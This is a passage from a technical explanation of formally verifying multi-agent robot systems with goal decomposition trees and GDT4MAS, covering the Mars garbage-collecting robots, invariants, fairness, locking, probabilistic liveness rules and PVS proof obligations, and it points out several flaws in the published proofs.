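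The size of the grid appears in goals 1 to 3 through the sets *grid* and *before*(pos), whose definitions contain the bounds as symbols. It does not appear in the satisfaction conditions of goals 5 to 16 on this branch.

### The end of the sweep

Mermet and colleagues define the last cell of the sweep separately for odd and even numbers of rows. The rule "stop on reaching the bottom right corner" does not account for this difference, and the proof for goal 27 would have exposed the mistake without anyone having to think of testing a grid with four rows. To justify stopping, one must prove *clean* = *grid* from the fact that r1 is in the last cell and has dealt with that cell and all those before it. If the last cell were always defined as the bottom right corner, the other w − 1 cells of the last row would come later in the sweep whenever the number of rows is even. They would be missing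 from *clean*, so the proof obligation would be false.

In fact, r1 never reaches goal 27. Goal 25 is lazy, so before r1 moves on, it checks whether it has already achieved that goal, and *clean* = *grid* is one of the two ways to achieve it. This condition is true once r1 has dealt with the last cell, so r1 stops. It would clean every grid just as well without goal 27.

The written argument also holds when r2 stands on the last cell of the sweep. r1 can't get past r2 there, since no cell comes after the last one, and the variant of goal 25 can never reach −1. Neither is necessary, because once r1 has dealt with the second-to-last cell, it has dealt with every cell except r2's, so *clean* = *grid* and r1 stops where it is. On the grid with three columns and two rows, if r2 is at (1, 2), r1 finishes at (2, 2) after five passes.

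Under the definition of lazy goals that Mermet and colleagues gave in 2008, goal 25 could not be lazy, because its satisfaction condition compares values before and after. If it were not lazy, r1 would take one more step, into r2's cell, and the loop would then end because *clean* = *grid* would still be true. The proof for goal 27 treats r2's presence on the last cell as a separate case, so this possibility was evidently considered.

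### Which grids the proof covers

The 2006 proof covers every environment that meets three conditions:

- The environment is a complete rectangle with at least two columns and at least two rows.
- r2 is in any cell except the top left one, where r1 starts.
- Any set of cells may contain garbage, with at most one piece in each.

There are no obstacles, and r1 can pass through r2's cell. For the 5 × 5 grid alone, the conditions allow 24 positions for r2. For each position, each of the other 24 cells may or may not hold garbage, which gives 2²⁴ layouts and a total of 402,653,184 instances. Bordini and colleagues checked 276 placements of two pieces of garbage, all with r2 in the same cell.

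The written proof doesn't seem to use the first condition's minimum of two rows and two columns. On a single row, r1 moves from left to right, and on a single column it moves down after every cell. The same obligations are true in both cases, as long as the grid has at least two cells so that r2 can be somewhere other than the start.

The condition on r2's position is different, because r1 would fail without it. Suppose r2 stands on the starting cell and r1 follows its tree anyway. On its first pass, r1 adds r2's cell to *clean*. But *before*(pos) never contains r2's cell, so *clean* can never again equal *before*(pos), and it can't equal *grid* either, so r1 never achieves goal 25. It would walk through the whole grid without cleaning another cell, then wait in the last one forever. This failure would show up in the proof at goal 4, where the obligation would fail because recording the first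 cell as clean violates the invariant that *clean* is a subset of *grid*.

Mermet and colleagues call the condition technical and write that a slight change to r1's tree would remove it. Starting r1 in the second cell of the sweep when r2 is in the first would also remove it. No cell of *grid* comes before the second one, so *clean* = *before*(pos) would again be true at the start, with both sets empty.

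Later descriptions of the result are slightly broader than the proof. Mermet and colleagues wrote in 2007 that it puts no constraint on the number of pieces, the size of the grid or the position of r2. *Companion paper of “Specifying and Verifying Holonic Agents with GDT4MAS”* (Mermet and Simon, 2009) describes a grid of any size with any number of pieces. But each cell holds at most one piece, so there can't be more pieces than cells, and r2's position is subject to the one exception. Neither restriction affects the main claim, that one proof covers infinitely many grids.

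### The robot at the incinerator

r2's tree has only three goals. The main one is that r2 is holding nothing and its cell is clean. A SyncSeqAnd splits it into picking up the garbage and burning it, with a lock on the contents of the cell in between. Picking up requires that there be garbage in the cell and that r2 be holding nothing. Afterwards r2 is holding the piece and the cell is clean. Burning requires that r2 be holding something, and it leaves r2 holding nothing. Since the lock keeps the cell clean in the meantime, both parts of the main goal are true at the end.

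This proof needs no variant because the tree has no loop. The proof does not depend on the size of the grid, and r2's position appears only as the constants x₂ and y₂.

Even so, the first version of this small tree lacked the precondition that r2 be holding nothing, an omission revealed when the proof for picking up failed. The AgentSpeak version needs no such precondition because r2's only plan is the single action burn(garb), and r2 never holds anything. Mermet and colleagues separated picking up from burning, which introduced a variable for whether r2 is busy, so they also had to require that r2 not be busy at the start.

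### How large the description is

r1's 30 goals stand against nine plans in AgentSpeak, and r2's three goals against one, mainly because the trees spell out the actions. The action next(slot) corresponds to goal 25 and the five goals below it, and drop corresponds to three goals because r1 also has to wait for r2. In the 13 goals that remain without such details, Mermet and colleagues count at most two subgoals each, whereas an AgentSpeak plan has up to three.

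Some of the remaining difference comes from repetition. In AgentSpeak, the same two plans take r1 to r2 and back, because the destination is an argument of the plan. The 2006 tree has four separate goals for each walk. Simon gives a parameterised tree of four goals for walking to any target. If r1 used it for both walks, its own tree would shrink from 30 goals to 24.

The number of goals and plans is a poor measure of the effort, though. An AgentSpeak plan is a line or two of code that a robot can run once someone has programmed the actions. Each goal in the tree also needs a satisfaction condition, and most goals need a proof. The AgentSpeak programs for both robots fit on two of Simon's slides, while the trees and their proofs fill a 22-page document. Many of the proofs are a line long or refer to an earlier one. The harder part was finding the formulas that make them so short, such as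 *clean* = *before*(pos).

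## What the proof assumes about the world, and how assumptions are relaxed

The proof for the two cleaning robots shows that r1 reaches a state where *clean* = *grid*. But *clean* is a variable in r1's own memory, so whether the floor is really free of garbage at that moment depends on what r1's actions do and on who else can put garbage on the floor.

### From r1's record to a clean grid

r1 can't satisfy *clean* = *grid* by staying still and adding every cell to its record at once, because only two of its actions change *clean*. In the 2006 proof by Mermet and colleagues, recordCleanCell requires r1's cell to have no garbage, and a successful pick removes the garbage and adds the cell to *clean* in the same step, so each cell is free of garbage when r1 records it. On a large grid, though, r1 may not finish until thousands of moves after it records a cell.

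To conclude that the cells are still clean at the end, one needs an invariant that the 2006 proof does not contain:

- For every cell c in *clean*, there is no garbage in c.

It is true at the start, because *clean* is empty, and the robots' actions preserve it:

- recordCleanCell and a successful pick add only r1's current cell, which is free of garbage afterwards.
- drop puts garbage in r1's current cell, but r1 drops garbage only in r2's cell. That cell is not in *grid*, so it can't be in *clean*.
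- r2 only removes garbage.
- r1's other actions change neither *clean* nor the garbage.

When *clean* = *grid*, the invariant implies that every cell except r2's is free of garbage.

The argument for drop uses the fact that r1 is in r2's cell, which the tree does not pass down. The context of drop comes from the satisfaction condition of the goal before it, which is only that r1's cell is empty and r1 is holding a piece. The designer would have to add r1's position, which is easy to prove because r1 stands still while it waits.

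The environment is a bigger problem. In the 2006 proof, the environment's invariant is simply "true", so garbage may appear anywhere between two actions. If the wind blows a piece into a cell that r1 has already recorded, r1 still achieves its goal and the proof of that goal is still correct, but the grid is dirty. The second claim therefore needs the assumption that nobody else adds garbage to the cells of *grid*. In the 2008 model of Mermet and colleagues, a designer can state it as a stable property of the environment, one for each cell c in *grid*:

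- □(¬G(c) ⇒ ○¬G(c))

Here G(c) means that there is garbage in c. Every other agent on the grid would then have to preserve these properties too.

The record lets r1 decide from memory when to stop. If the main goal were "no cell of *grid* contains garbage", r1 would have to evaluate this condition after every pass of its main loop, but its tree only tests the cell r1 is in.

### Actions and sensors that match their descriptions

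The proof obligations for an action assume that its postcondition holds after the action. For a step to the right, the postcondition is x′ = x + 1, where x is r1's own coordinate. Suppose a wheel slips on the first step of a row. Now x refers to the second cell, but r1 is still in the first. It looks at the first cell again and records the second one as clean. From then on it is one cell behind, so it never looks at the last cell of the row. r1 may still reach *clean* = *grid*, and the proof obligations all remain true, because they are about the action as the designer described it.

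A more careful description would give r1's moves a GPF, like that of moveRight. The loops that take r1 to r2 and back would then need either a limit on failed moves, like the gripper's limit of three attempts, or a proof that uses probabilities.

The proof also assumes that r1 perceives the floor correctly. To decide whether its cell is clean, r1's tree tests G(x, y), the actual state of the cell. In the 2008 report, Mermet and colleagues show how to separate what an agent perceives from what is there. Their example is an agent that sees in black and white. One environment variable holds an object's colour, and a second, *bw*, holds what the agent sees. The environment's invariant requires *bw* to be "black" if the colour is dark enough and "white" otherwise. The agent can access *bw* but not the colour.

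For r1, a designer could add a variable S(x, y) that is true when the sensor reports garbage. If S and G always agree, the old proof still works. If the sensor sometimes misses small pieces, the invariant can only be S(x, y) ⇒ G(x, y). Then the absence of a report does not imply that the cell is clean, so the designer can no longer prove the precondition of recordCleanCell. The proof fails at the goal where the faulty sensor would do harm, but only if the designer has included the sensor in the model.

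### One action at a time

The schemas also depend on two assumptions about time, which Mermet and colleagues state in the 2007 paper. Actions are *atomic*, meaning nothing can interrupt them, and the actions of different agents are *interleaved*, meaning they happen one after another in some order.

Suppose two agents each add one to a shared counter that starts at 3. If their actions are atomic, the counter ends at 5, whichever agent goes first. But if adding takes time, both agents may read 3 and write 4. Each has done what its description seems to require, x′ = x + 1, but one addition is lost.

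The 2006 proof relies on atomicity when r1 sets its number of attempts to 0 before gripping. Resetting the number does not affect the garbage, so Mermet and colleagues conclude that the garbage is still there when the action ends. This is correct only if nobody can take it during the action. The SyncSeqAnd lock then keeps the garbage there until r1 starts trying to grip it.

When a real action takes too long to count as atomic, the designer can describe it as two actions, one for its beginning and one for its end. Other agents can then act in between, so the designer has to lock the environment variables that matter or find a proof that doesn't need them.

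Interleaving doesn't require the robots to take turns or work at the same speed, and the proof covers every possible order of their actions. However, in one of those orders, r1 keeps acting and r2 never does.

### Waiting for r2

This order matters when r1 brings a piece to r2 and the previous piece is still in r2's cell. r1 has to wait, and nothing in its own tree makes the cell empty. Its waiting goal is an *external goal*, a leaf that has a satisfaction condition but no action. The designer links it to a goal of another agent, here r2's main goal. According to the schema that Mermet and colleagues give in 2007, there are three things to prove:

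1. r2's goal is necessarily satisfiable.
2. When r2 achieves its goal, r1's condition is true.
3. Whenever r1 is waiting, r2 will eventually achieve its goal.

The first is true because both of r2's actions, picking up and burning, always succeed.

For the second, r1's condition is that its cell is empty and it is holding a piece. Let *pos* be r1's position, *pos₂* r2's position and *busy* the fact that r1 is holding a piece. r2's goal guarantees ¬G′(pos₂), so the obligation is essentially:

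- pos = pos₂ ∧ busy ∧ pos′ = pos ∧ busy′ = busy ∧ ¬G′(pos₂) ⇒ ¬G′(pos′) ∧ busy′

The two equations with primes are true because *pos* and *busy* are internal variables, and r1 does not change them while it waits.

The third requires considering everything r2 might be doing. The waiting goal is lazy, so r1 waits only if there is garbage in r2's cell.

| What r2 is doing | Can r1 be waiting? | What happens next |
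|---|---|---|
| Starting on its main goal | Yes | r2 picks up the garbage and burns it |
| Picking up the garbage | Yes | r2 burns it |
| Burning the garbage | No, because r2's cell is empty | |
| Nothing | Yes | The garbage triggers r2's tree |

The last row depends on an assumption. Mermet and colleagues argue in the 2006 proof that r2 can't remain idle, since its precondition is true and the garbage should have triggered its tree. But a run in which r2 never gets to act is a possible interleaving, and in that run r1 waits forever. A *fairness* assumption rules it out:

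- □(□able ⇒ ◇acts)

The written proof assumes, without stating it, that if r2 is able to act from some time onwards, it eventually does. This is reasonable for two robots with their own processors and power supplies. If both programs share a processor, whether the assumption holds depends on how the operating system divides the time between them.

Fairness matters only for liveness. Even if r2 never acts, r1 never drops a piece onto another one.

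Robot r1 must not lock r2's cell before finding it empty. If r1 locked the cell while still waiting, r2 couldn't remove the garbage, and both robots would be stuck.

r2 waits for r1 as well, since it has nothing to do until r1 brings garbage. Mermet and colleagues express this with r2's triggering context instead of a second external goal, so the proof that r2 achieves its goal does not depend on r1. If two agents had external goals that referred to each other, each might always succeed provided that the other did, and yet both might wait forever. The third condition should exclude such circles, but the 2007 paper describes it only in words and gives no formula for it. It also covers only external goals that a single other agent can achieve.

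### Several robots of each kind

In 2009, Mermet and Simon extended goal decomposition trees to whole multi-agent systems under the name GDT4MAS. The model groups agents into types. Déhais and colleagues explain that all agents of a type have the same tree and the same proof obligations. Each agent has its own internal variables.

Mermet and Simon report that they used GDT4MAS to verify a version of the Mars scenario with several robots of r1's type (collectors) and several of r2's type (burners), in which collectors take garbage to the nearest burner. They write that the complexity of the proof does not depend on the number of robots.

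This independence follows from the way the schemas treat environment variables. The proof for one collector already allows these variables to change between the collector's actions in any way that preserves the environment's invariant, whether one robot or a hundred caused the changes. A second collector has the same tree as the first, so it has the same proof. Each type's actions must preserve the environment's invariant, and this too requires only one proof per type.

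By contrast, a model checker that records the position of every robot on a 5 × 5 grid must distinguish 25 positions for one robot, 15,625 combinations for three and about 95 trillion for ten. Some automatic methods also work for any number of agents and avoid this growth in other ways.

Having collectors go to the nearest burner requires little extra proof. A collector can store its target's position in internal variables, and since burners do not move, its distance to the target still falls with every step. There must be at least one burner for a nearest one to exist.

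The drawback is that each agent can rely on very little. Suppose two collectors are in the same cell and both see a piece of garbage there. After the first takes it, the second tries to pick up garbage from an empty cell, which violates the precondition of pick. To prevent this, a designer can lock the cell from the moment a collector looks at it, or add a way for the collector to recover when the garbage is gone. Locks take extra work to implement and make collectors wait for each other.

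Waiting also becomes more complicated, because two collectors may be waiting for the same burner. Each time the burner empties its cell, the second collector may drop its piece before the first one does. If this keeps happening, the first collector never gets its turn, even though the burner keeps acting and so satisfies the fairness assumption. If no new garbage arrives, the second collector eventually runs out of pieces and the first can finish. If garbage keeps arriving, either the robots need a queue or the proof needs a stronger fairness assumption, under which an agent that repeatedly gets the chance to act eventually takes it.

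A proof that covers any number of robots also can't rely on how many there are. If a swarm's protocol works only with ten or more robots, whoever writes the proof has to add that minimum as an assumption and use it in the proof.

### Burners that break down

*Specifying and verifying holonic agents with GDT4MAS* (Mermet and Simon, 2010) extended the model to holonic agents, which consist of other agents, so it can describe a robot that does several things at once. In the companion paper, Mermet and Simon divide each burner into an arm and an incineration system. The arm puts garbage into a tank that holds ten pieces, and a conveyor belt starts once the tank contains at least three. If the incinerator's temperature is abnormal, a supervisor marks the burner as down. Each collector has a motor and a tracker, which watches the target burner and chooses another if it breaks down.

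The original proof assumed that r2 always works, and the new version drops this assumption. With T as the number of pieces in the tank, the main goal of a burner becomes:

- status = up ⇒ (its cell is clean ∧ T < 10)

A burner that breaks down satisfies this condition immediately, even if there is still garbage in its cell. A collector waiting there therefore can't conclude that the cell is empty when the burner has achieved its goal, unless it also knows that the burner has not broken down.

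The walk to a burner also needs a different termination argument, because the distance can increase when the collector changes its target. If burners never recover, the variant can be a pair of numbers, the number of working burners followed by the distance to the target. A breakdown lowers the first number, and each step between breakdowns lowers the second. The first can fall only finitely often, and the second can't fall forever between breakdowns, so the walk must end. If burners could recover, a collector might walk back and forth forever between two that fail in turn.

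### An agent's goal and a property of the whole system

In the abstract of their 2024 article, Déhais and colleagues write that GDT4MAS does not allow the proof of liveness properties. This seems to contradict the proof for the cleaning robots, where every loop has a variant and r1 is certain to achieve its goal. However, that proof concerns a single agent and a single run of its tree:

- □(start(root) ⇒ ◇sat(root))

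Whenever the agent starts on its main goal, it eventually achieves it. This liveness property does not imply that the agent ever starts, or that the result lasts once other agents act. Déhais and colleagues explain that, for the system as a whole, GDT4MAS proves invariants, which are safety properties.

Two agents and a lamp illustrate the difference. Agent A starts whenever the lamp is off and turns it on, and agent B starts whenever the lamp is on and turns it off. Each has a tree with a single action that always succeeds, so both agents always achieve their goals. But the lamp never stays on, and the system never comes to rest. One has to consider both trees and their triggering contexts together to discover this.

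The third condition for external goals is a small-scale liveness property of the system, because it concerns what r2 will do while r1 waits. In the robot proof, Mermet and colleagues established it by going through r2's three goals.

### Actions with random effects

*Vérification formelle de propriétés de vivacité pour des SMA stochastiques* (Déhais, Mermet and Bonnet, 2023) extends GDT4MAS with probabilities and with rules for proving liveness properties of whole systems. The 2024 article is its journal version.

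In the model, an action can have several outcomes, and the probability of each may depend on the current values of variables. An agent may also choose between subgoals at random. Suppose it has three ways to achieve a goal and chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it tries the first and fails, it chooses between the other two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which keeps their ratio the same.

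Safety proofs hardly change, because every possible outcome, however unlikely, must preserve the invariants. Someone also has to prove that the probabilities are always between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

Liveness proofs change more. In the 2023 example, a producer has a private stock and keeps running its tree while the stock is above zero. Each run reduces the stock by one with probability 2/3 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The stock would not be a variant under the schema for Iter, because the attempt to reduce it can fail any number of times, just as a gripper can miss any number of times. But the probability of failing n times in a row is (1/3)ⁿ, which for ten failures is about one in 59,000. The stock therefore reaches zero with probability 1, although no fixed number of runs is certain to be enough.

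To prove that a property P eventually becomes true and stays true, Déhais and colleagues look for a variant V, whose values are non-negative whole numbers, such that:

- no action can increase V;
- while P is false, every tree contains an action that the agent has a chance of reaching and that can reduce V.

The system must also be unable to stop while P is false. If P stayed false forever, V would keep falling with probability 1, which is impossible for a non-negative whole number.

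The 2023 argument for this rule has two gaps. First, it rules out runs in which P eventually stays false, but not runs in which P switches between true and false forever. This doesn't affect the producer, because its stock never increases and so stays at zero once it gets there. Second, a positive chance of reducing V is not always enough. Suppose the chance is 1/4 on the first attempt, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The probability that every attempt fails is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals 1/2. This can happen because probabilities may depend on a variable that counts the attempts. A fixed minimum chance, such as the producer's 2/3, excludes it.

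These rules wouldn't directly cover r1's gripper if its limit of three attempts were removed, because r1 repeats its attempts in a loop inside its tree, and the rules require every run of a tree to have finitely many actions. To apply them, the designer would have to move gripping into a separate tree that makes one attempt per run and starts again after each miss, as the producer does.

Déhais and colleagues use the variant rule to prove that a whole system terminates, meaning that no agent is running its tree and no triggering context is true. Their example also has a consumer, which runs when a shared stock is greater than one and takes one or two units from it. The natural variant for the consumer is the shared stock, but the producer keeps adding to it. So they first prove that the producer stops for good, then consider only what happens after that, when nothing can increase the shared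 stock.

The proof for the producer also needs fairness. Its variant is an internal variable, so Déhais and colleagues consider only the producer's own actions. Their argument that the producer can run as often as necessary, since otherwise it would have finished, overlooks a producer that still has stock but never gets a turn. In the 2024 article, Déhais and colleagues say that the order in which agents act can be random, which offers a way to justify fairness. If two agents are equally likely to act at each step, the probability that a given agent gets no turn in 20 steps is less than one in a million, and the probability that it never gets another turn is zero.

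For systems that should never terminate, Déhais and colleagues consider *recurrence*, which means that a property becomes true again and again. Their example is □◇(stock > 50). The stock may fall below 50 any number of times, but it always rises above 50 again later. A collector that repeatedly sweeps a grid where new garbage keeps arriving could have a similar requirement, □◇¬G(c) for every cell c. Each cell would then be clean again and again, even if the whole grid were never clean at once.

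## What proof tools can check and where they need help

Mermet and colleagues wrote the 2006 proof for the cleaning robots by hand. Software could take over three tasks in such a proof, which differ greatly in difficulty: generating the proof obligations from the goal tree, proving them, and devising the formulas they contain, such as satisfaction conditions and variants. The tools for goal decomposition trees generate the obligations and pass them to a general-purpose theorem prover, but the designer must devise the formulas.

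Generating obligations is mechanical because each schema is a fixed pattern, but there are many formulas to write out. With the schemas of 2006 and 2007, r1's 30 goals produce almost 80 obligations: 37 for the decompositions, 37 for the actions, and a few for initialisation and for waiting for r2.

### From krt to PVS

In 2007, Mermet and colleagues were planning to add krt, a theorem prover for the B method, to GdtEditor, the program that turns trees into Java code. They chose krt because their obligations look much like those of B once the software has made the substitutions. They wrote that preliminary tests confirmed the choice, but gave no figures. They expected krt to fail to prove a small percentage of the true obligations on its own, and its interactive mode lets a person help with those. If it failed on 5%, a person would have to help with about four of the obligations from r1's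 tree.

The later tools instead use PVS (Prototype Verification System), a proof environment with ready-made theories of sets and arithmetic. Its logic is typed, which means every variable has a declared type such as "whole number" or "set of cells". *A new proof system to verify GDT agents* revises the schemas so that more proofs succeed, though its abstract doesn't give the number. By 2015, according to Mermet and Simon's *Using GDT4MAS as a Formal Support for Engineering Multi-Agents Systems*, a platform could run a specification step by step and write out its obligations for PVS. In 2024, Déhais and colleagues still described the same arrangement, with an external prover such as PVS doing the proofs.

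Mermet and Simon consider verification the hardest part, and they see an organisational advantage in separating it from design. Developers who are not at ease with formal methods can design the tree, and an expert in the prover can verify it. But if an obligation is false, the expert has to go back to the developer, because it cannot be proved.

### Eighteen theorems and a missing lock

*Using Proof Failures to Help Debugging MAS* (Mermet and Simon, 2019) reports an experiment with PVS. In its example, which has no grid, a producer turns its own wheat into flour, one pound at a time, and puts it on a shelf that holds up to two pounds. A consumer takes two pounds of flour from the shelf to make a bag of bread. The producer may start when it has wheat and the shelf holds less than two pounds, and the consumer may start when the shelf holds at least two.

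Each agent has a tree of three goals. The producer's main goal, A, is a SeqAnd of the actions B, which uses up a pound of wheat, and C, which puts a pound of flour on the shelf. The producer's wheat is an internal variable, but the flour on the shelf is an environment variable because all agents can change it. Mermet and Simon deliberately left out the lock that should protect this environment variable between B and C.

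The platform generated 18 theorems for PVS from the two trees. A general strategy called *grind*, which simplifies the formulas and does routine arithmetic without human help, proved 16 of them and left two unfinished.

One of the two states that B followed by C achieves A. Let f₀ and f₁ be the flour on the shelf before and after B, and f₂ and f₃ the flour before and after C. For the flour, the theorem is essentially:

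- f₀ < 2 ∧ f₁ = f₀ ∧ f₃ = f₂ + 1 ⇒ f₃ = f₀ + 1

When PVS cannot finish a proof, it displays the assumptions it has and the formula it could not derive from them. Here that formula was f₂ = f₀. PVS had already proved the part about the wheat, so it no longer appeared. The assumptions include f₁ = f₀, so the proof is missing f₂ = f₁, the claim that nobody changes the flour between the two actions, which only a lock can guarantee.

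The other theorem states that C preserves the environment's invariant, 0 ≤ f ≤ 2. PVS could not prove 1 + f₂ < 3, because it knew only that f₂ was at most 2. The same lock is missing, but the consequence is different, as a run with two producers shows. Each starts with five pounds of wheat, and the shelf is empty:

| Step | Action | Flour on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Producer 1 uses wheat | 0 |
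| 2 | Producer 1 puts flour on the shelf | 1 |
| 3 | Producer 1 uses wheat | 1 |
| 4 | Producer 2 uses wheat | 1 |
| 5 | Producer 2 puts flour on the shelf | 2 |
| 6 | Producer 1 puts flour on the shelf | 3 |

Mermet and Simon ran this sequence on their platform and saw the stock reach 3. Testing with a single producer would never reveal the overfull shelf, and even with two it appears only if the actions happen in certain orders. After they replaced SeqAnd with SyncSeqAnd and locked the flour, PVS proved everything.

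They attribute the failure for A to interference between a producer and a consumer. But under their starting conditions, one producer and one consumer can't interfere in this way. While the producer is between B and C, the shelf holds at most one pound, so a consumer can't start. A consumer that started earlier must already have taken its two pounds, or the shelf would have been too full for the producer to start. The theorem is still false, because the schema allows any other agents to be present. A designer who knows there will only ever be one producer could do without the lock, but would need a different proof.

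In the only count of this kind that Mermet and Simon report, PVS proved 16 of 18 theorems. The other two were false, so it proved every true theorem it was given. But this is weak evidence of how strong the prover is, because the example is small, with only six goals. Neither tree contains a loop, so nobody had to supply a variant, and all the arithmetic is adding and subtracting small numbers.

The proof covers infinitely many instances, because the amount of wheat is a symbol and the number of agents doesn't appear. The size of the shelf could be a symbol too. Suppose the shelf has room for k pounds and the producer starts only when f₀ < k. With the lock, f₂ = f₀, so f₃ = f₀ + 1 ≤ k. This is no harder for a prover than the version with k = 2.

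### Leaving out an equation instead of computing a projection

The theorem for A also shows a way around a problem with the 2008 schemas, which use projection to forget what an agent knew about environment variables. Mermet and colleagues warn that computing a projection is very hard in general, even in propositional logic. Software can approximate it by projecting each part of a formula separately, but this may lose too much information. For example, forgetting y in x = y ∧ y = 3 should give x = 3. But when the two parts are projected separately, neither restricts x, so the approximation leaves no information about x. Mermet and colleagues also point out that an exact projection can be written in many equivalent ways, and a prover may succeed with one and fail with another.

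In the theorem for A, nothing is projected. The flour after B and the flour before C simply have different names, f₁ and f₂, and no equation connects them. For the wheat, which is internal, the theorem includes the corresponding equation. The effect is the same as with an exact projection because of a general rule of logic. Whenever u does not occur in ψ, these two formulas are equivalent:

- (there is a u such that φ(u)) ⇒ ψ
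- for every u: φ(u) ⇒ ψ

A projection is a formula of the form "there is a u such that φ(u)". When it is an assumption, the software can drop the quantifier and treat u as another variable. This makes the theorem longer, because a goal deep in the tree includes assumptions about earlier instants.

The theorem also includes the invariants at all four instants, whereas the 2007 schema for SeqAnd assumed them only at the start. This would solve the problem with the robot that records a load's weight, because the obligation would include the invariant at the moment of recording.

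All of this happens before the prover starts, and PVS can't check whether the generator has done it correctly. If a programming error made the generator add f₂ = f₁ even without a lock, PVS would prove all 18 theorems for the faulty producer. The designer therefore has to trust the generator as well as the prover. The schemas depend on proofs written for human readers in the companion paper by Mermet and colleagues.

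### Why no prover can settle every obligation

In first-order logic, a prover that searches systematically will eventually find a proof of any formula that is true under every interpretation of its symbols. For other formulas, the search may run forever, and no algorithm can tell in advance, for every formula, whether the search will find a proof. Logicians call such a problem semidecidable. If a prover has run for an hour without a result, its user may not be able to tell whether it needs more time or no proof exists.

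Obligations about whole numbers can be harder to prove. When formulas can both add and multiply unknown numbers, Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies. For any consistent list of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a computer can use, some true statements do not follow from it. But an algorithm can decide every formula in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition and comparison but no multiplication of unknowns.

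Many of the robots' obligations are of this easier kind. When r1 is to the right of r2 and steps left, the obligation is that x > x₂ and x′ = x − 1 imply |x′ − x₂| = |x − x₂| − 1. The prover can decide this for all whole numbers at once without help. The grid's bounds cause no difficulty either, because the proof only compares them with r1's position.

The sweep is different. To express how many cells come before r1, Mermet and colleagues use a formula that begins with

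- (y − ymin) × (xmax − xmin + 1).

The number of cells in the completed rows is the number of those rows times the width of the grid. On a grid five cells wide, this is 5 × (y − ymin), which stays within Presburger arithmetic, where an algorithm can decide every formula. If the width is a parameter, the formula multiplies two unknowns, and no algorithm can decide all formulas of that kind.

That doesn't make a particular obligation hard. The main argument of the robot proof avoids the product by working with sets of cells. It needs facts such as "if a finite set loses a member, its size falls by one", which a prover can take from a library. Choosing the formulation well can make a proof much easier to find, and Mermet and Simon say that they designed their proof system to generate theorems that standard strategies have a good chance of proving. Déhais and colleagues go further, writing that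 theorem proving, though undecidable, is often close to polynomial in practice, meaning that the work grows moderately with the size of the problem. This can only describe the obligations that people usually write, and doesn't guarantee that the next one will be as easy to prove.

Methods restricted to propositional logic, such as GOAL's, avoid undecidability because there are only finitely many combinations of true and false to try. But they require a separate proof for each grid size. Mermet and colleagues mention that PROSOCS, a system for logic-based agents with a proof procedure in Prolog, has the same restriction.

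### What a checker would find in the robot proof

Human readers of the 2006 proof can usually tell what its formulas should be, even where a symbol is wrong. A prover has only the formulas as they stand. Several of them would cause trouble:

| Place | As written | As needed |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of *clean* | The number of cells r1 has dealt with | The set of those cells |
| Definition of *before*(pos) | The number of cells before pos | The set of those cells |
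| Name of r1's invariant | The same as the name of r2's invariant | A different name |
| Goal 7, set the counter to 0 | nbAttempts = 0 | nbAttempts′ = 0 |
| Goal 16, step towards r2 from the right | \|x − 1 − x₂\| = x − x₂ | \|x − 1 − x₂\| = x − 1 − x₂ |

The arithmetic error for goal 16 would do no harm, because it is in the argument and not in the obligation. A prover would do its own arithmetic and find the obligation true. But the missing prime in goal 7 affects the obligation. Without it, the satisfaction condition requires the counter to have been 0 before r1 set it to 0, which is false when r1 has already gripped another piece.

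PVS would find the confusion between numbers and sets before it tried to prove anything, because *clean* ⊆ *grid* makes no sense if *clean* is a number. Treating both *clean* and *before*(pos) as sets would fix the error and match how the proof uses them. Keeping *before*(pos) as a number and requiring only that *clean* have that many members would also satisfy the type checker, but the proof would fail. Suppose r1 is in the second cell of the first row and *clean* contains only that cell. One cell comes before r1 and *clean* has one member, so the requirement holds. But when r1 records its current cell, *clean* stays the same, so the variant of the main loop does not decrease.

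The 2007 paper also omits a prime. It gives the guaranteed property on failure for gripping as nbAttempts′ = nbAttempts + 1 ∧ nbAttempts < 3, together with the facts that the garbage is still there and r1 is still holding nothing. The full proof has nbAttempts′ < 3. When r1 has tried twice, nbAttempts = 2, so the printed formula allows a third miss, which raises the counter to 3. The next attempt would need a counter below 3, so the context obligation of the loop is false under the printed formula. Mermet and colleagues write that this obligation "clearly" holds, and it does with nbAttempts′ < 3, the formula they meant.

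#### Two obligations that are really false

The 2006 document also has problems that are not misprints. It gives the proof for a single attempt to grip as "Obvious". The postcondition of pick requires that the counter increases by one and that, if it has reached 3, r1 is holding the piece, the garbage is gone from the cell and *clean* contains the cell. For the first two attempts, it requires only that the counter increases. It therefore allows r1 to be holding a piece while the garbage is still on the floor. This is neither the success nor the failure that the tree provides for, so a prover could not show that one of the two must occur. If one assumes instead that everything a postcondition doesn't mention stays the same, the first two attempts always miss, which isn't how the gripper is meant to behave either. The designer has to add that on each of these attempts, either all three changes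 happen or none of them does.

The other false obligation concerns the sweep. Goal 26 moves r1 by one step. Unless r1 has already finished, its satisfaction condition requires that

- r1 move to a neighbouring cell,
- the new cell come later in the sweep than the old one,
- *clean* stay the same.

In the proof for goal 25, the loop around this step, Mermet and colleagues conclude that the cells before r1's new position are exactly its old position and the cells before that. This holds only if r1 has moved to the next cell of the sweep, but the condition also allows r1 to step down in the middle of a row, since every cell of the next row comes later in the sweep.

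Suppose again that the grid has three columns and two rows and that r2 is at (3, 2). r1 records its cell, (1, 1), and then steps down to (1, 2). The new cell is a neighbour and comes later in the sweep, so the condition of goal 26 is true. The variant of goal 25 has reached its lowest value, −1, because r1 has passed r2's place in the order. The lowest-value obligation now requires *clean* to contain all the cells before (1, 2), apart from r2's. But *clean* contains only (1, 1), so the obligation is false because (2, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 2) are missing.

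r1 never makes this move, because its tree sends it down only at the end of a row. The robot is correct, but the condition of goal 26 does not pass on enough information for the goal above it. It is easy to strengthen. With pos₂ as r2's position, one can replace "later in the sweep" with

- *before*(pos′) = (*before*(pos) ∪ {pos}) ∖ {pos₂}.

Goal 28, where r1 takes the step, needs the same condition. A step along a row satisfies the condition because it leads to the next cell of that row, and a step down satisfies it because r1 moves down only at the end of a row. With this change, the argument for goal 25 works as written. The claim that r1 deals with every cell on a grid of any size still holds, but the written proof did not quite establish it.

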